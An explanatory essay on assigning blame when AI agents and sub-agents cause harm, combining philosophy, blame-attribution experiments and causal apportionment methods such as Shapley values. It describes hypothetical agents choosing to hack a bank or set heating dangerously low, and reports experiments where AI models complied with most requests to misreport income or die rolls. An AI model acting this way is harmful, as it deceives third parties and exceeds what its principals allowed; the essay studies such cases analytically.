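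Fischer thinks Ernie's responsibility depends on whether he acts from a mechanism that is his own and suitably responsive to reasons. Someone who begins with John and Mary will probably conclude that Ernie is responsible, while someone who begins with Diana may conclude that he is not. Fischer calls this a stalemate because nothing in the argument shows which story should come first. This seems fair, and it means Mele's story alone does not refute compatibilism.

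Other compatibilists accept that Ernie is not responsible but deny that he is like everyone else, because another agent planned his life. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If the answer is determinism, the first premise assumes what the argument has to prove. If it is determinism combined with Diana's manipulation, the second premise is false, because ordinary people, unlike Ernie, were not manipulated.

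The remaining possibility is that manipulation alone makes Ernie unfree. To test this, Kearns imagines a universe that is not deterministic, in which Ernie has a small chance every few seconds of becoming incapacitated. By luck this never happens, and he does everything Diana planned. Kearns argues that even if Ernie is unfree in this story, it would not follow that ordinary people in a deterministic world are unfree in the same way. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, adds that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support Mele's argument either.

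Nearly all of this debate is about Ernie, but whether Diana is to blame is a separate question. Suppose the event she wanted is a murder. She controlled what she made, knew the murder would follow and intended it. If Fischer is right, her plan does not excuse Ernie, but nothing in his argument excuses her. Even if Ernie is not responsible, Diana still planned a murder. She escapes blame only if she fails one of the conditions for responsibility herself, for instance because determinism rules out responsibility for everyone.

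So showing that either a made agent or its maker is to blame does not clear the other. This undermines a premise Sparrow needs, that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Diana's case suggests otherwise, since Ernie could be as autonomous as anyone and she would still have arranged the murder.

The developer's staff in the heating case are responsible for much less than Diana is, because they did not want the pipes to burst and could at most have known that their agents make certain mistakes at a certain rate. They are responsible for more than parents like John and Mary, who had little say in what their son would be like, because they deliberately shaped the model's behaviour and could test the result before selling it.

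### Harm done through others

Outside philosophy, people usually do wrong through someone else by persuading them. In Blomberg's example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone. In a comparison case, Stringer himself shoots at Mouzone, also with an 80% chance of killing him.

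Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing whether he acts through a gun or through Omar. People directly control only their decisions and movements, such as moving a finger or speaking, and everything after that depends on the world. If the death comes about as Stringer intended and foresaw, he is fully to blame for it. Omar is fully to blame as well, which is the main difference between him and a gun. Criminal law would treat Stringer differently in the two cases, for reasons close to Hart and Honoré's principle about free and informed acts, but Blomberg thinks morality should not copy the law here.

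Michael Zimmerman defends a related claim, that a later agent's free act does not in itself reduce the responsibility of the person who acted earlier. He rejects the picture of responsibility as a pie in which a larger slice for one person leaves less for the others. The later agent may still matter indirectly. If Stringer had thought Omar would never turn to violence, Stringer would be less to blame because of that belief, not because Omar acted freely.

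Some philosophers set stricter conditions than Blomberg does, holding that one person is responsible for another's act only if they authorised it or the other was acting under their direction. On these views, Stringer might not be responsible for what Omar did, because he gave Omar information but no orders. Someone who instructs an AI agent to do harm would be responsible, because the instruction is the kind of direction these views require.

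Theories of complicity, or taking part in someone else's wrong, fit the heating case less well. Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. His view is useful for a bombing raid with hundreds of planes, where no single crew changes the outcome. But the property firm intended to take part in saving money, not in causing pipes to burst.

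Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much the person contributed, how freely and knowingly they did so, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. This helps to distinguish the firm, which set the goal and the permissions, from a controller manufacturer that had never heard of the building. However, the account applies only where there is a main wrongdoer. If the sub-agent cannot do wrong, the firm's staff cannot be complicit with it. They are to blame for their own carelessness, which led to harm partly through the sub-agent.

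### Whether enabling harm is less bad when the maker supplied the agent

Many people think that causing harm directly is worse than enabling someone else to cause it. Stabbing a man seems worse than selling a knife to his killer, even if the seller had suspicions. If this principle applies to AI agents, people who cause harm through them are somewhat less to blame than if they had caused it directly.

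In a hypothetical case, a landlord who wants to drive out his tenants builds an agent and tells it to make the flats too cold to live in. The agent starts a sub-agent, which chooses 3°C. The landlord says that he only enabled this and that the sub-agent picked the temperature.

Enabling a harm often seems less bad than doing it, for several reasons, but most of them don't excuse the landlord. A killer who buys a knife has his own aims, while the sub-agent got its aim from the landlord. It is also doubtful that the sub-agent can answer for what it did, as the killer can. A knife seller usually doesn't want anyone to die, but the landlord wanted the flats to be cold. The sub-agent might have refused the task, but that only made the plan less likely to work, like using a gun that sometimes jams.

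The landlord may have been less certain of the result than if he had turned down the heating himself. This can reduce his blame, especially if the sub-agent did something much worse than he asked, but it does so because he knew less, as it would if he had used an unreliable thermostat. So a person who made and instructed an agent can still be excused for limited knowledge or control, but acting through the agent does not seem to reduce their blame any further.

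Variant B is harder because no human both made and instructed the sub-agent. The developer made the model, and the firm set the goal. Only the upstream agent did both, and it may not be capable of deserving blame. The developer and the firm can each say, with some justification, that they only enabled the harm. But neither can point to an independent wrongdoer between them and the tenants, so the usual reason for blaming an enabler less mostly doesn't apply. Their blame should depend on what each could have known and prevented.

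### Whether an AI system can be to blame

Sparrow's argument that a machine cannot be to blame depends on a link between blame, punishment and suffering. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* rejects his conclusion, arguing that future autonomous military robots could be morally responsible and blameworthy. On this view, whether people would have reason to punish them depends on why people find it reasonable to punish humans. If the purpose of punishment is to make offenders suffer as they deserve, there is little reason to punish a machine that cannot suffer. If the purpose is to prevent further wrongs, changing the machine's behaviour might be enough. Sparrow would probably answer that this is repair, and that people do not blame the things they repair.

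Another argument for AI blameworthiness rests on an agent's ability to respond to reasons. An investigator could rerun the sub-agent with a forecast of hard frost and see whether it raises the setting, then tell it that a baby lives in the coldest flat. If its choices changed in sensible ways, it would be responding to reasons, including some moral ones. On Fischer's account, that is a large part of what responsibility requires. A critic can reply that a system might pass such tests by reproducing patterns in human writing without understanding why a cold baby matters. Philosophers have no agreed test for telling this kind of imitation from understanding.

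Nyholm denied responsible agency to self-driving cars because they could not understand criticism, or defend and change their conduct in response to it. Today's language-model agents can discuss their reasons at length, admit mistakes and revise a plan, so the argument is weaker against them than it was against a car in 2017. These abilities do not prove that they are responsible agents, because an agent may apologize well without feeling any guilt, and its account of why it acted may be false.

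Blomberg's condition about motives raises a different difficulty. Training changes a model's internal settings directly, which looks like implanting motives by bypassing its reasoning. But small children also acquire many of their values before they can reason about them, and Ernie's entire character came from how Diana arranged his atoms. If Ernie can be responsible, then being designed does not by itself rule out responsibility in an AI system. The better argument against blaming today's systems is that they may not understand or feel what blame is about, though whether they do is an open question.

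Whether AI systems can be to blame would also affect how people should treat them. Sparrow points out that if people could punish a machine in the full sense, they would owe it something for punishing it by mistake. Blomberg suggests that Stringer may commit a further wrong against Omar by making him guilty of murder. If AI systems can be to blame, the landlord may likewise have wronged his agent by setting it to work against the tenants.

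## Checking blame judgments for known distortions

A landlord who uses an AI agent to turn down the heating and force his tenants out seems no less to blame than one who turns it down himself. But people who heard only about the first landlord would probably judge him more gently, since experiments have repeatedly found that people are lenient towards someone who does harm through an intermediary.

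These reactions matter because American juries usually decide whether a company was careless and whether the harm falls within the risks it created. Judges draw on the same intuitions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) points out that decisions on legal causation often rest on common sense. Engineers investigating an accident often rely on common sense too, and they have no judge to instruct them. An intuition is a distortion if it depends on something that should not matter, such as how many parts of a system a description mentions.

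### The bank-hacking experiments

Carro and Lagnado gave British and American participants a short story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. In the basic version, a user called Henry Brown asks the system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack the bank. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Brown and the AI each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without Brown and without the AI.

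Fifty people read the basic version. Four further studies had about 160 participants each, and each participant read one version of the story. The table gives the average causal ratings from three of those studies, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Version of the story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | – |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | – |
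| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | – |
| The AI orders Brown to hack the bank | 84 | 56 | – |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | – |
| Brown orders the hacking, and the developer had ignored a test result | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| The AI chooses hacking, and the developer had skipped tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

Participants saw Brown as the main cause when he ordered the crime, even though the AI carried it out, but saw the AI as the main cause when it chose the crime. Letting the AI also choose its own goal made no significant further difference. Summers's evidence for Hart and Honoré's principle about free and informed acts concerned human choices. These results suggest that people extend something like that principle to AI systems.

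When the two swapped roles, participants judged the human more harshly than the AI for the same choice. Brown scored 93 for choosing to hack, and the AI scored 80. This could be a bias against humans or a reasonable response to the story. A person can easily ignore a chatbot's instruction to "generate money quickly", whereas people build AI systems to do what users ask.

Participants thought a developer that had skipped safety tests was about as much a cause as the AI that did the hacking, and they blamed the developer more. This is evidence against a responsibility gap, at least as a prediction about whom people will blame. But the developer in the story was obviously at fault, so the result does not show how people would judge a careful one.

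### Splitting the AI into two components

The fifth study is the most relevant to chains of agents. About 80 people read a version in which the AI chose the hacking and was split into a language model, which interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. Brown's average causal rating was 25.0, compared with 50.9 when the story presented the AI as a single system, and his average blame rating was 28.2, compared with 49.7. His ratings were lower even though nobody had told participants to divide a fixed amount of responsibility. When Brown ordered the hacking, splitting the AI did not significantly change his ratings.

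The drop from 50.9 to 25.0 compares people recruited for two separate studies, so the researchers did not assign participants at random to one description or the other. The single-system version also ended by explaining that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, a detail that the two-component version left out and that may have drawn attention to his motives.

A fairer comparison may be with the 50 people in the first study, who read about a single system and no campaign. They gave Brown a rating of 42.2, which reduces the drop from about 26 points to 17. A 17-point gap would still rarely arise by chance in groups of this size, so the effect is probably real but smaller than it first appears. The same comparison nearly removes another reported effect, that mentioning the developer lowers the user's rating, because Brown was rated 38 in that version.

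Brown's causal and blame ratings in the paper's text match its tables, but one of the AI's causal ratings does not. According to the text, splitting the AI into two components lowered its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7, the average of the two. In the tables, 68.7 is the rating of the language model alone, and the tool's rating is 78.4. The average is therefore about 73.5, so the AI's rating fell by roughly half as much as reported.

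Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over the components and so left less for Brown. They compare this to earlier findings that people hold each agent less responsible when several agents' acts would each have been enough to cause an outcome. The comparison is imperfect, because the model and the tool worked in sequence and the hack needed both. Whatever the explanation, Brown did and knew the same things in both versions, so it is hard to see why he should be less responsible in one of them. Lawyers could describe most AI agents as one system or as several components, and a lawyer defending the user would have good reason to list the components.

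### Harm done through other people

People were lenient about indirect harm long before AI agents existed. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, asked 150 people about a company that sells a cancer drug for $3 a pill. Some read that the company raised the price to $9, and others that it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how unethical the company's behaviour was, the first group rated it 6.85 and the second group 5.05, although the patients in the second story were worse off. People who saw both stories side by side thought the sale was worse.

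Two later experiments set the final price at $9 in all four cases and varied what the company knew and controlled. In one, 518 people each rated a single case, and in the other, 43 people rated all four.

| What the company did | Rating when people saw one case | Rating when people saw all four |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the rights to a company that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
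| Sold the rights, knowing the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another company to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw one case were lenient about all three indirect methods, even when the company had arranged the price by contract. Those who compared the cases were lenient only when it was unclear what the company had foreseen or controlled. This supports the view that the landlord can be excused for limited knowledge or control, but not for using an agent. The second experiment was small and could have missed a modest difference. Paharia and colleagues also accept that comparing cases is not always the better way to judge, since it can give too much weight to whatever is easiest to compare.

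Before giving their rating, some participants considered whether the company had sold the drug to avoid bad publicity. They judged the company about one point more harshly than participants who considered this afterwards.

In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), participants played for real money and could punish each other. Groups of four divided 20 points. One player, the dictator, could give everyone 5 points, or could keep 9, give 9 to a second player and give 1 to each of the other two. The dictator could also let the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

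Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. Dictators who delegated lost 1.31 points when the second player chose the unfair split, and the second player lost 3.96. When the game ran for ten rounds, players who had seen this happen repeatedly were no harder on dictators who delegated.

Some of this leniency is reasonable, because the second player was free to be fair and often was. Bartling and Fischbacher propose that a player's responsibility depends on how much their move raised the probability of the unfair split. About 39% of all games ended unfairly, and delegating raised that probability only to 40%, so on this measure a dictator who delegated had about 2% of the responsibility. But compared with the fair split he could have guaranteed, delegating raised the probability from zero to 40%, which would give him 40% of the responsibility. Like Shen and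 colleagues' method, the measure makes a common fault look small.

In another version of the game, the dictator could delegate only to a die, which produced the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, he lost 2.98 points, more than when he delegated to a person but less than the 4.64 he lost for choosing the unfair split himself. Observers therefore gave him some credit for leaving the result to chance, even though a die cannot share the blame.

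Leniency is much harder to defend when the intermediary has no choice. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found that observers punished people less for keeping money from a poorer player when the money passed through a completely passive intermediary. In a related experiment, *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* found that observers also punished the intermediary more, although it could not have produced a fair outcome. The script in variant A has no choice either, so a jury might go easier on the property firm because the script lowered the heating.

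### Whether people behave worse through a machine

An intermediary can also change what people do. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, 17% of dictators delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% when somebody could, which suggests that many were trying to avoid blame. The option to delegate did not lead to more harm overall. With punishment possible, 39% of games ended unfairly with that option and 38% without it.

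In experiments reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), delegating to a machine made people less honest. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

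In one study, about 95% of people who reported die rolls themselves were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to tell the machine which number to report for each roll, and about 50% when they trained it by choosing a set of example reports. Honesty fell to about 15% among people who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated cheated at almost the same rates as in the first.

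Köbis and colleagues had to define honesty differently for each method, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead. They think the dial and the examples made cheating easier because people could get the machine to lie without telling it how.

When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both machines and other people, the amount of cheating they asked for did not reliably differ between the two. In a similar study about paying tax, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

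The larger difference was in how the agents responded. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied with about 60% of such requests in the tax study and 95% in the die-roll study. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's request was the most effective remedy tested.

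Observers' leniency can be a mistake, but the dishonesty in these experiments is real misconduct. Vagueness should not excuse people who use it partly to avoid asking openly for something wrong. But most vague requests are innocent. The property firm had no reason to want burst pipes, and "cut heating costs" is an ordinary request.

### Checks for an investigator or a jury

The evidence does not support correcting for these distortions by adding a fixed amount to the human's share of the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed automated drivers less than human ones and another in which they blamed them more. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI instead of another person.

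How responsible people say someone is may also differ from how much they punish that person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held people slightly less responsible when they followed a human's advice than when they followed an AI's, but did not punish them any less.

A more practical approach is to change one feature of the case, see whether the judgment changes, and then ask whether anything justifies the difference.

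| Check | What to compare | What would justify a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Redescribe the AI as one unit | The same events with one AI system and with several agents | The person knew about or controlled some agents but not others |
| Swap the human and the AI | The same role, information and permissions for each | One could understand or refuse more than the other |
| Remove the intermediary | The actual case beside one where the person did the harm directly | The person foresaw or controlled less in the actual case |
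| Make the intermediary passive | The actual case and one where a simple device passes on the person's choice | The actual intermediary had a real choice |
| Spell out the instruction | The vague request and an explicit request for what happened | The person had an innocent reason for being vague |

### Two checks on variant B

To check whether the number of steps is affecting blame, two assessors could read different descriptions of the same case. The first would read that the property firm asked an agent to cut heating costs, that the agent wrote a script and started a sub-agent, and that the sub-agent lowered the setting. The second would read only that the firm asked its AI system to cut heating costs and that the system lowered the setting. The check uses two people because one person who read both would probably try to be consistent. If the first assessor blames the firm much less,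 the extra steps may be distracting attention from the firm's own conduct, which was to allow any setting and check nothing for weeks.

The shorter description is not necessarily fairer, because it leaves out that the firm may not have known about the sub-agent, which could reduce its blame. Both assessors should therefore learn what the firm knew. If the sub-agent ran on another developer's model, it would also be wrong to merge the agents when judging the companies that supplied them, because the merged description would leave out a possible defendant.

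**Human and AI.** Suppose a heating technician had received the sub-agent's task, with the same information and permissions. If the technician lowered the heating on a freezing night, many people would blame the technician and give less thought to the firm than they would in the AI case. Part of that difference is justified. A firm can reasonably expect a trained technician to know that pipes freeze in January, but it had no similar reason to trust a sub-agent it had never tested. So the firm is more to blame in the AI case.

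A closer human comparison is an office temp who knows nothing about heating. Giving that person unlimited control of the building's heating in winter would be plainly careless. An assessor who would blame the firm for trusting the temp, but excuses it for trusting an untested sub-agent, needs to explain why the sub-agent deserved more trust.

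## Dividing responsibility along the chain

Suppose the property firm, the developer and the controller's maker were all partly at fault in the heating case. Moral blame doesn't have to add up to 100%, but the tenants lost $100,000, and a court has to decide how much of that each company pays. The court could draw on four methods, which measure different things.

| Method | What it measures | Do the results add up to the whole? |
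|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect effects | How much of an act's effect passes through a later agent | Only with an extra term for interaction |
| Degree of responsibility | How close an act came to being decisive | Usually not |
| Shapley value | The average difference each party's fault makes | Yes |
| Legal apportionment | How far each party fell short of proper conduct | Yes, but someone may be unable to pay |

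### Direct and indirect effects

Leaving out the minimum temperature could burst the pipes in two ways: the script itself might set the temperature dangerously low, or the missing limit might make the sub-agent more likely to do so. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives formulas for separating such routes. One of its examples is a discrimination case in which an American court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race "and everything else had been the same". This question concerns the direct effect of race on the decision, excluding any effect through the employee's qualifications.

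Let A be the omission of the minimum temperature, M the sub-agent lowering the setting, and Y the pipes bursting. Suppose the sub-agent lowers the setting with probability 0.5 if the script has no minimum and 0.1 if it has one. The table gives invented probabilities that the pipes burst.

| | Sub-agent lowers the setting | Sub-agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Script has no minimum | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Script has a minimum | 0.3 | 0 |

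The 0.3 allows for a sub-agent that finds a way around the limit. The total effect of the omission is the difference it makes to the probability of a burst:

P(Y | A) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

P(Y | not A) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.03

Total effect = 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.47

For the natural direct effect, Pearl would remove the minimum from the script but have the sub-agent behave as if the minimum were still there. In the formula, m stands for either thing the sub-agent might do:

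NDE = Σ [P(Y | A, m) − P(Y | not A, m)] × P(m | not A)

= (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.1 + (0.2 − 0) × 0.9 = 0.23

For the natural indirect effect, the minimum stays in the script, but the sub-agent behaves as it would without one:

NIE = Σ P(Y | not A, m) × [P(m | A) − P(m | not A)]

= 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.1) + 0 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.12

The two effects add up to 0.35, which leaves 0.12 of the total. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, explain what this remainder means. Acid reflux can damage the gullet, and the damage can lead to cancer. If the damage heals once the reflux stops, the reflux has to cause the damage and also continue for the cancer to develop. The omission in the heating case similarly does two things, because it makes a low setting more likely and also makes a low setting more dangerous. Their formula for this mediated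 interaction gives the missing amount:

(0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0) × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.12

The interaction does not belong to either route alone, so expert witnesses have some choice in how to assign it. An expert could start from the script without a minimum and ask what adding one would have prevented. Pearl's formulas then give a direct effect of 0.35 and an indirect effect of 0.24, because each now includes the interaction. So the route through the sub-agent accounts for 26% or 51% of the omission's effect, depending on where the expert starts. It is better to report the interaction separately.

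The whole 0.47 is the effect of the omission, and the formulas divide it between routes rather than between parties. It would therefore also be a mistake to charge the direct effect to the developer and the indirect effect to the sub-agent or its supplier. The formulas are still useful if the developer argues that it should pay less because the sub-agent made its own choice. With these numbers, that argument applies to at most 0.24 of the 0.47.

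These simple formulas assume that no hidden factor influences both the sub-agent and the pipes. A firm that is desperate to save money might push its agents towards low settings and also neglect to insulate its pipes, which would make low settings look more dangerous than they are. Pearl points out that even without hidden factors, natural effects are hard to measure in people, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. This is less of a problem with software, because an investigator who has a complete saved copy of the sub-agent can restart it from the same state with and without a minimum in the script.

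### Effects that pass through several agents

Pearl's formulas work well for a single handoff, but "through the sub-agent" is harder to define when agents act many times and respond to each other. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with a simulated hospital patient who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, an AI recommends a treatment, which a clinician accepts or overrides.

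Suppose the patient dies, and the simulation shows that a different recommendation would probably have saved them. The other treatment may not have been any better. The recommendation might have helped only because the clinician would have reacted to it by overriding the AI. To measure how much of the effect runs through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of events, which look like this in the heating case:

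1. The upstream agent includes a minimum temperature, and the investigator records what the sub-agent then does.
2. The upstream agent leaves the minimum out, as it actually did.
3. The upstream agent leaves the minimum out, but the sub-agent does what it did in the first version. Any other agents do what they actually did.

The agent-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third and second versions. If the pipes survive in the third version, the omission caused the damage through the sub-agent's behaviour.

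Pearl's method of tracing effects along chosen paths compares only two versions of events, and it can give odd results when agents take turns. In the simulations, it could assign an effect to the clinician's decisions even when the clinician accepted every recommendation, while the agent-specific effect was correctly zero. The agent-specific effect was often large when the clinician overrode the AI. At a fairly high level of trust, nearly 40% of the AI actions that would very probably have changed the outcome had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75.

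Agent-specific effects calculated separately do not add up to the total effect, and in one set of tests the discrepancy was as large as 95%. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the total effect in two stages. It first separates the part that passes through later decisions from the part that passes through changes in the patient's condition, then divides the first part among the agents. In the paper's main example, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 54% from changes in the patient's condition.

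They suggest using such figures to adjust blame. A clinician who could not have been expected to predict the AI's later responses would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it. This sensibly allows for limited foresight, but the figure depends on a judgment about what the clinician should have known.

The method gives a score of zero to an agent that can only instruct others, which is a weakness when applying it to chains of AI agents. In another experiment, a language model told two other agents which objects to collect and where to take them. When the researchers made one of these agents pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions accordingly, but it still scored zero because it could not act on the environment directly. A coordinating agent placed between the upstream agent and the sub-agent would likewise score zero, however bad its instructions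 were. The calculation also needs assumptions about how chance affects each decision, and in a test where the researchers knew the true model, using the wrong assumption made the estimates considerably less accurate.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an act came to being decisive. Their starting point is an early version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, under which each of several sufficient commands is a cause by itself. An act that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For any other act the degree is

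1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and each voter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, and each voter scores 1/6.

These scores need not add up to 1. The six voters in the close election have a combined score of 6, and the eleven in the landslide have 11/6. The scores also ignore the size of a contribution. In one example from Chockler and Halpern, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. They give each person a score of 1/2 and propose to weight the scores by the size of the load. But by their own definition each should score 1, because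 removing either load would have saved the porch, and weighting would not change that. They accept that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score.

Suppose the upstream agent starts five sub-agents, and each sends the controller a command that would burst the pipes by itself. Any one command would be decisive only if the other four were absent, so k is 4 and each sub-agent scores 1/5.

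If the upstream agent had started 100 such sub-agents, each would score 1/100. A company could therefore lower the score of every agent it runs by running more of them, without improving its conduct. Doing so would also lower the scores of other companies' agents. If companies X and Y each run one of the agents, each agent scores 1/2. If X then adds three more, the score of Y's agent drops to 1/5, even though Y's conduct hasn't changed.

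Counting by maker removes this dilution. The investigator uses one variable per maker, recording whether any of its agents sent a dangerous command. A single maker scores 1 whether it made five copies or 100, because the outcome depends on that maker without anything else having to change. With two companies, X and Y, each scores 1/2 however many agents either runs.

"Maker" can mean more than one party, so it helps to ask which party could have stopped all the copies with one decision. If five firms each ran one agent on the same flawed model, each firm would score 1/5. The model's developer would score 1 if correcting the model would have stopped all five commands. Counting by maker works less well if the agents behaved badly for unrelated reasons, because no single decision would then have stopped them all.

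Backup systems cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, the control script scores 1 if the investigator may imagine the backup script running and somehow failing. If that is too far-fetched, someone would first have to remove the backup script, and the control script's score drops to 1/2. It seems wrong that writing a second dangerous script could halve responsibility for the first.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining it as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and each knows that exactly one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thinks that every rifle is equally likely to be loaded, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In a negligence claim, a court would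 use the probabilities that a careful company would have assigned.

### Shapley values

A voter who decides an election 1–0 and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have a degree of responsibility of 1, although the second shares the result with 99 others. Halpern wanted to use the Shapley value to distinguish such cases. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide what a group produces among its members. It would give the first voter the whole result and the second 1/100 of it.

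The method needs an estimate of the harm for every combination of parties. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, call this a group's potential damage. In the heating case, the property firm's fault was leaving the permissions open, the developer's was releasing a model that omits safety limits, and the controller maker's was accepting any setting. Suppose these are the expected losses in thousands of dollars, with careful conduct in place of any fault not listed:

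| Faults present | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Firm only | 10 |
| Firm and developer | 60 |
| Firm and controller's maker | 30 |
| All three | 100 |
| Any combination without the firm | 0 |

The Shapley value divides responsibility by adding the parties' faults one at a time and assigning each party the increase in expected loss when its fault is added. Because that increase depends on the order, each party's share is its average increase over all possible orders, of which there are six for three parties.

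| Order in which the faults arrive | Firm | Developer | Controller's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, developer, maker | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Firm, maker, developer | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Developer, firm, maker | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Developer, maker, firm | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Maker, firm, developer | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Maker, developer, firm | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **51.7** | **31.7** | **16.7** |

In the first row, the firm's fault alone creates an expected loss of 10, the developer's fault raises it from 10 to 60, and the controller maker's raises it from 60 to 100. The general formula does the same averaging for n parties:

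φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is a group of parties that does not include party i, |S| is the number of parties in the group, and v(S) is the expected loss from the group. The sum covers every such group. The firm pays more than half because the other two faults do no damage without the firm's fault.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value in the second stage of their method and list four properties that only the Shapley value combines. The shares add up to the total, a party that makes no difference gets no share, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, and a party's share depends only on the differences that party makes and never falls when they grow. These are reasonable requirements for dividing a bill, and *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) uses similar ones to argue that the Shapley value is the best way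 for members of a price-fixing cartel to divide the compensation they owe.

Some harm would have been likely even if everyone had been careful. Under the approach in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026), nobody is responsible for the part of the risk that no one could have prevented. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed 20% of the time for the first car and 60% for the second, so there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both had braked. Of the remaining 0.88, the first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was more able to stop.

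The shares are only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate them. Suppose the developer's expert persuades the court that the faults of the firm and developer together would cause an expected loss of 40 instead of 60. The developer's share falls from 31.7 to 28.3 and the firm's from 51.7 to 48.3, while the controller maker's rises from 16.7 to 23.3. The firm and the developer therefore have a reason to agree on the lower estimate.

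The number of combinations also doubles with each extra party. Three companies have eight, but the 134 sub-agents that Claude Code averaged on one set of hard tasks have more than 10⁴⁰. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that published experiments with Shapley methods have stopped at about 1,000 agents, and presents a related method that reached 1,670 times as many. This growth is a problem for developers who want to use Shapley values to divide rewards among agents in training, but usually not for a court, because it divides damages among companies.

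Counting by company instead of by agent also prevents a company's share from depending on how many copies of an agent it runs, a problem that affects Shapley values too. If company X ran four agents that each sent a command sufficient to cause the damage and company Y ran one, counting by agent would assign X 80% of the damage, while counting by company would assign each half.

### From causal shares to fault shares

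The firm's 51.7% measures how much difference its fault made, not how bad its conduct was. Suppose someone at the firm merely accepted the default permissions, while the developer had known for a year that its model left out safety limits and had warned nobody. The expected losses, and therefore the Shapley values, would be the same. But most people would think the developer should pay more.

Dehez and Ferey treat causation and degree of misconduct as two distinct bases for dividing damage. In a later paper, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), they show that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to the process proposed in the American *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which apportions harm first by causation and then by responsibility.

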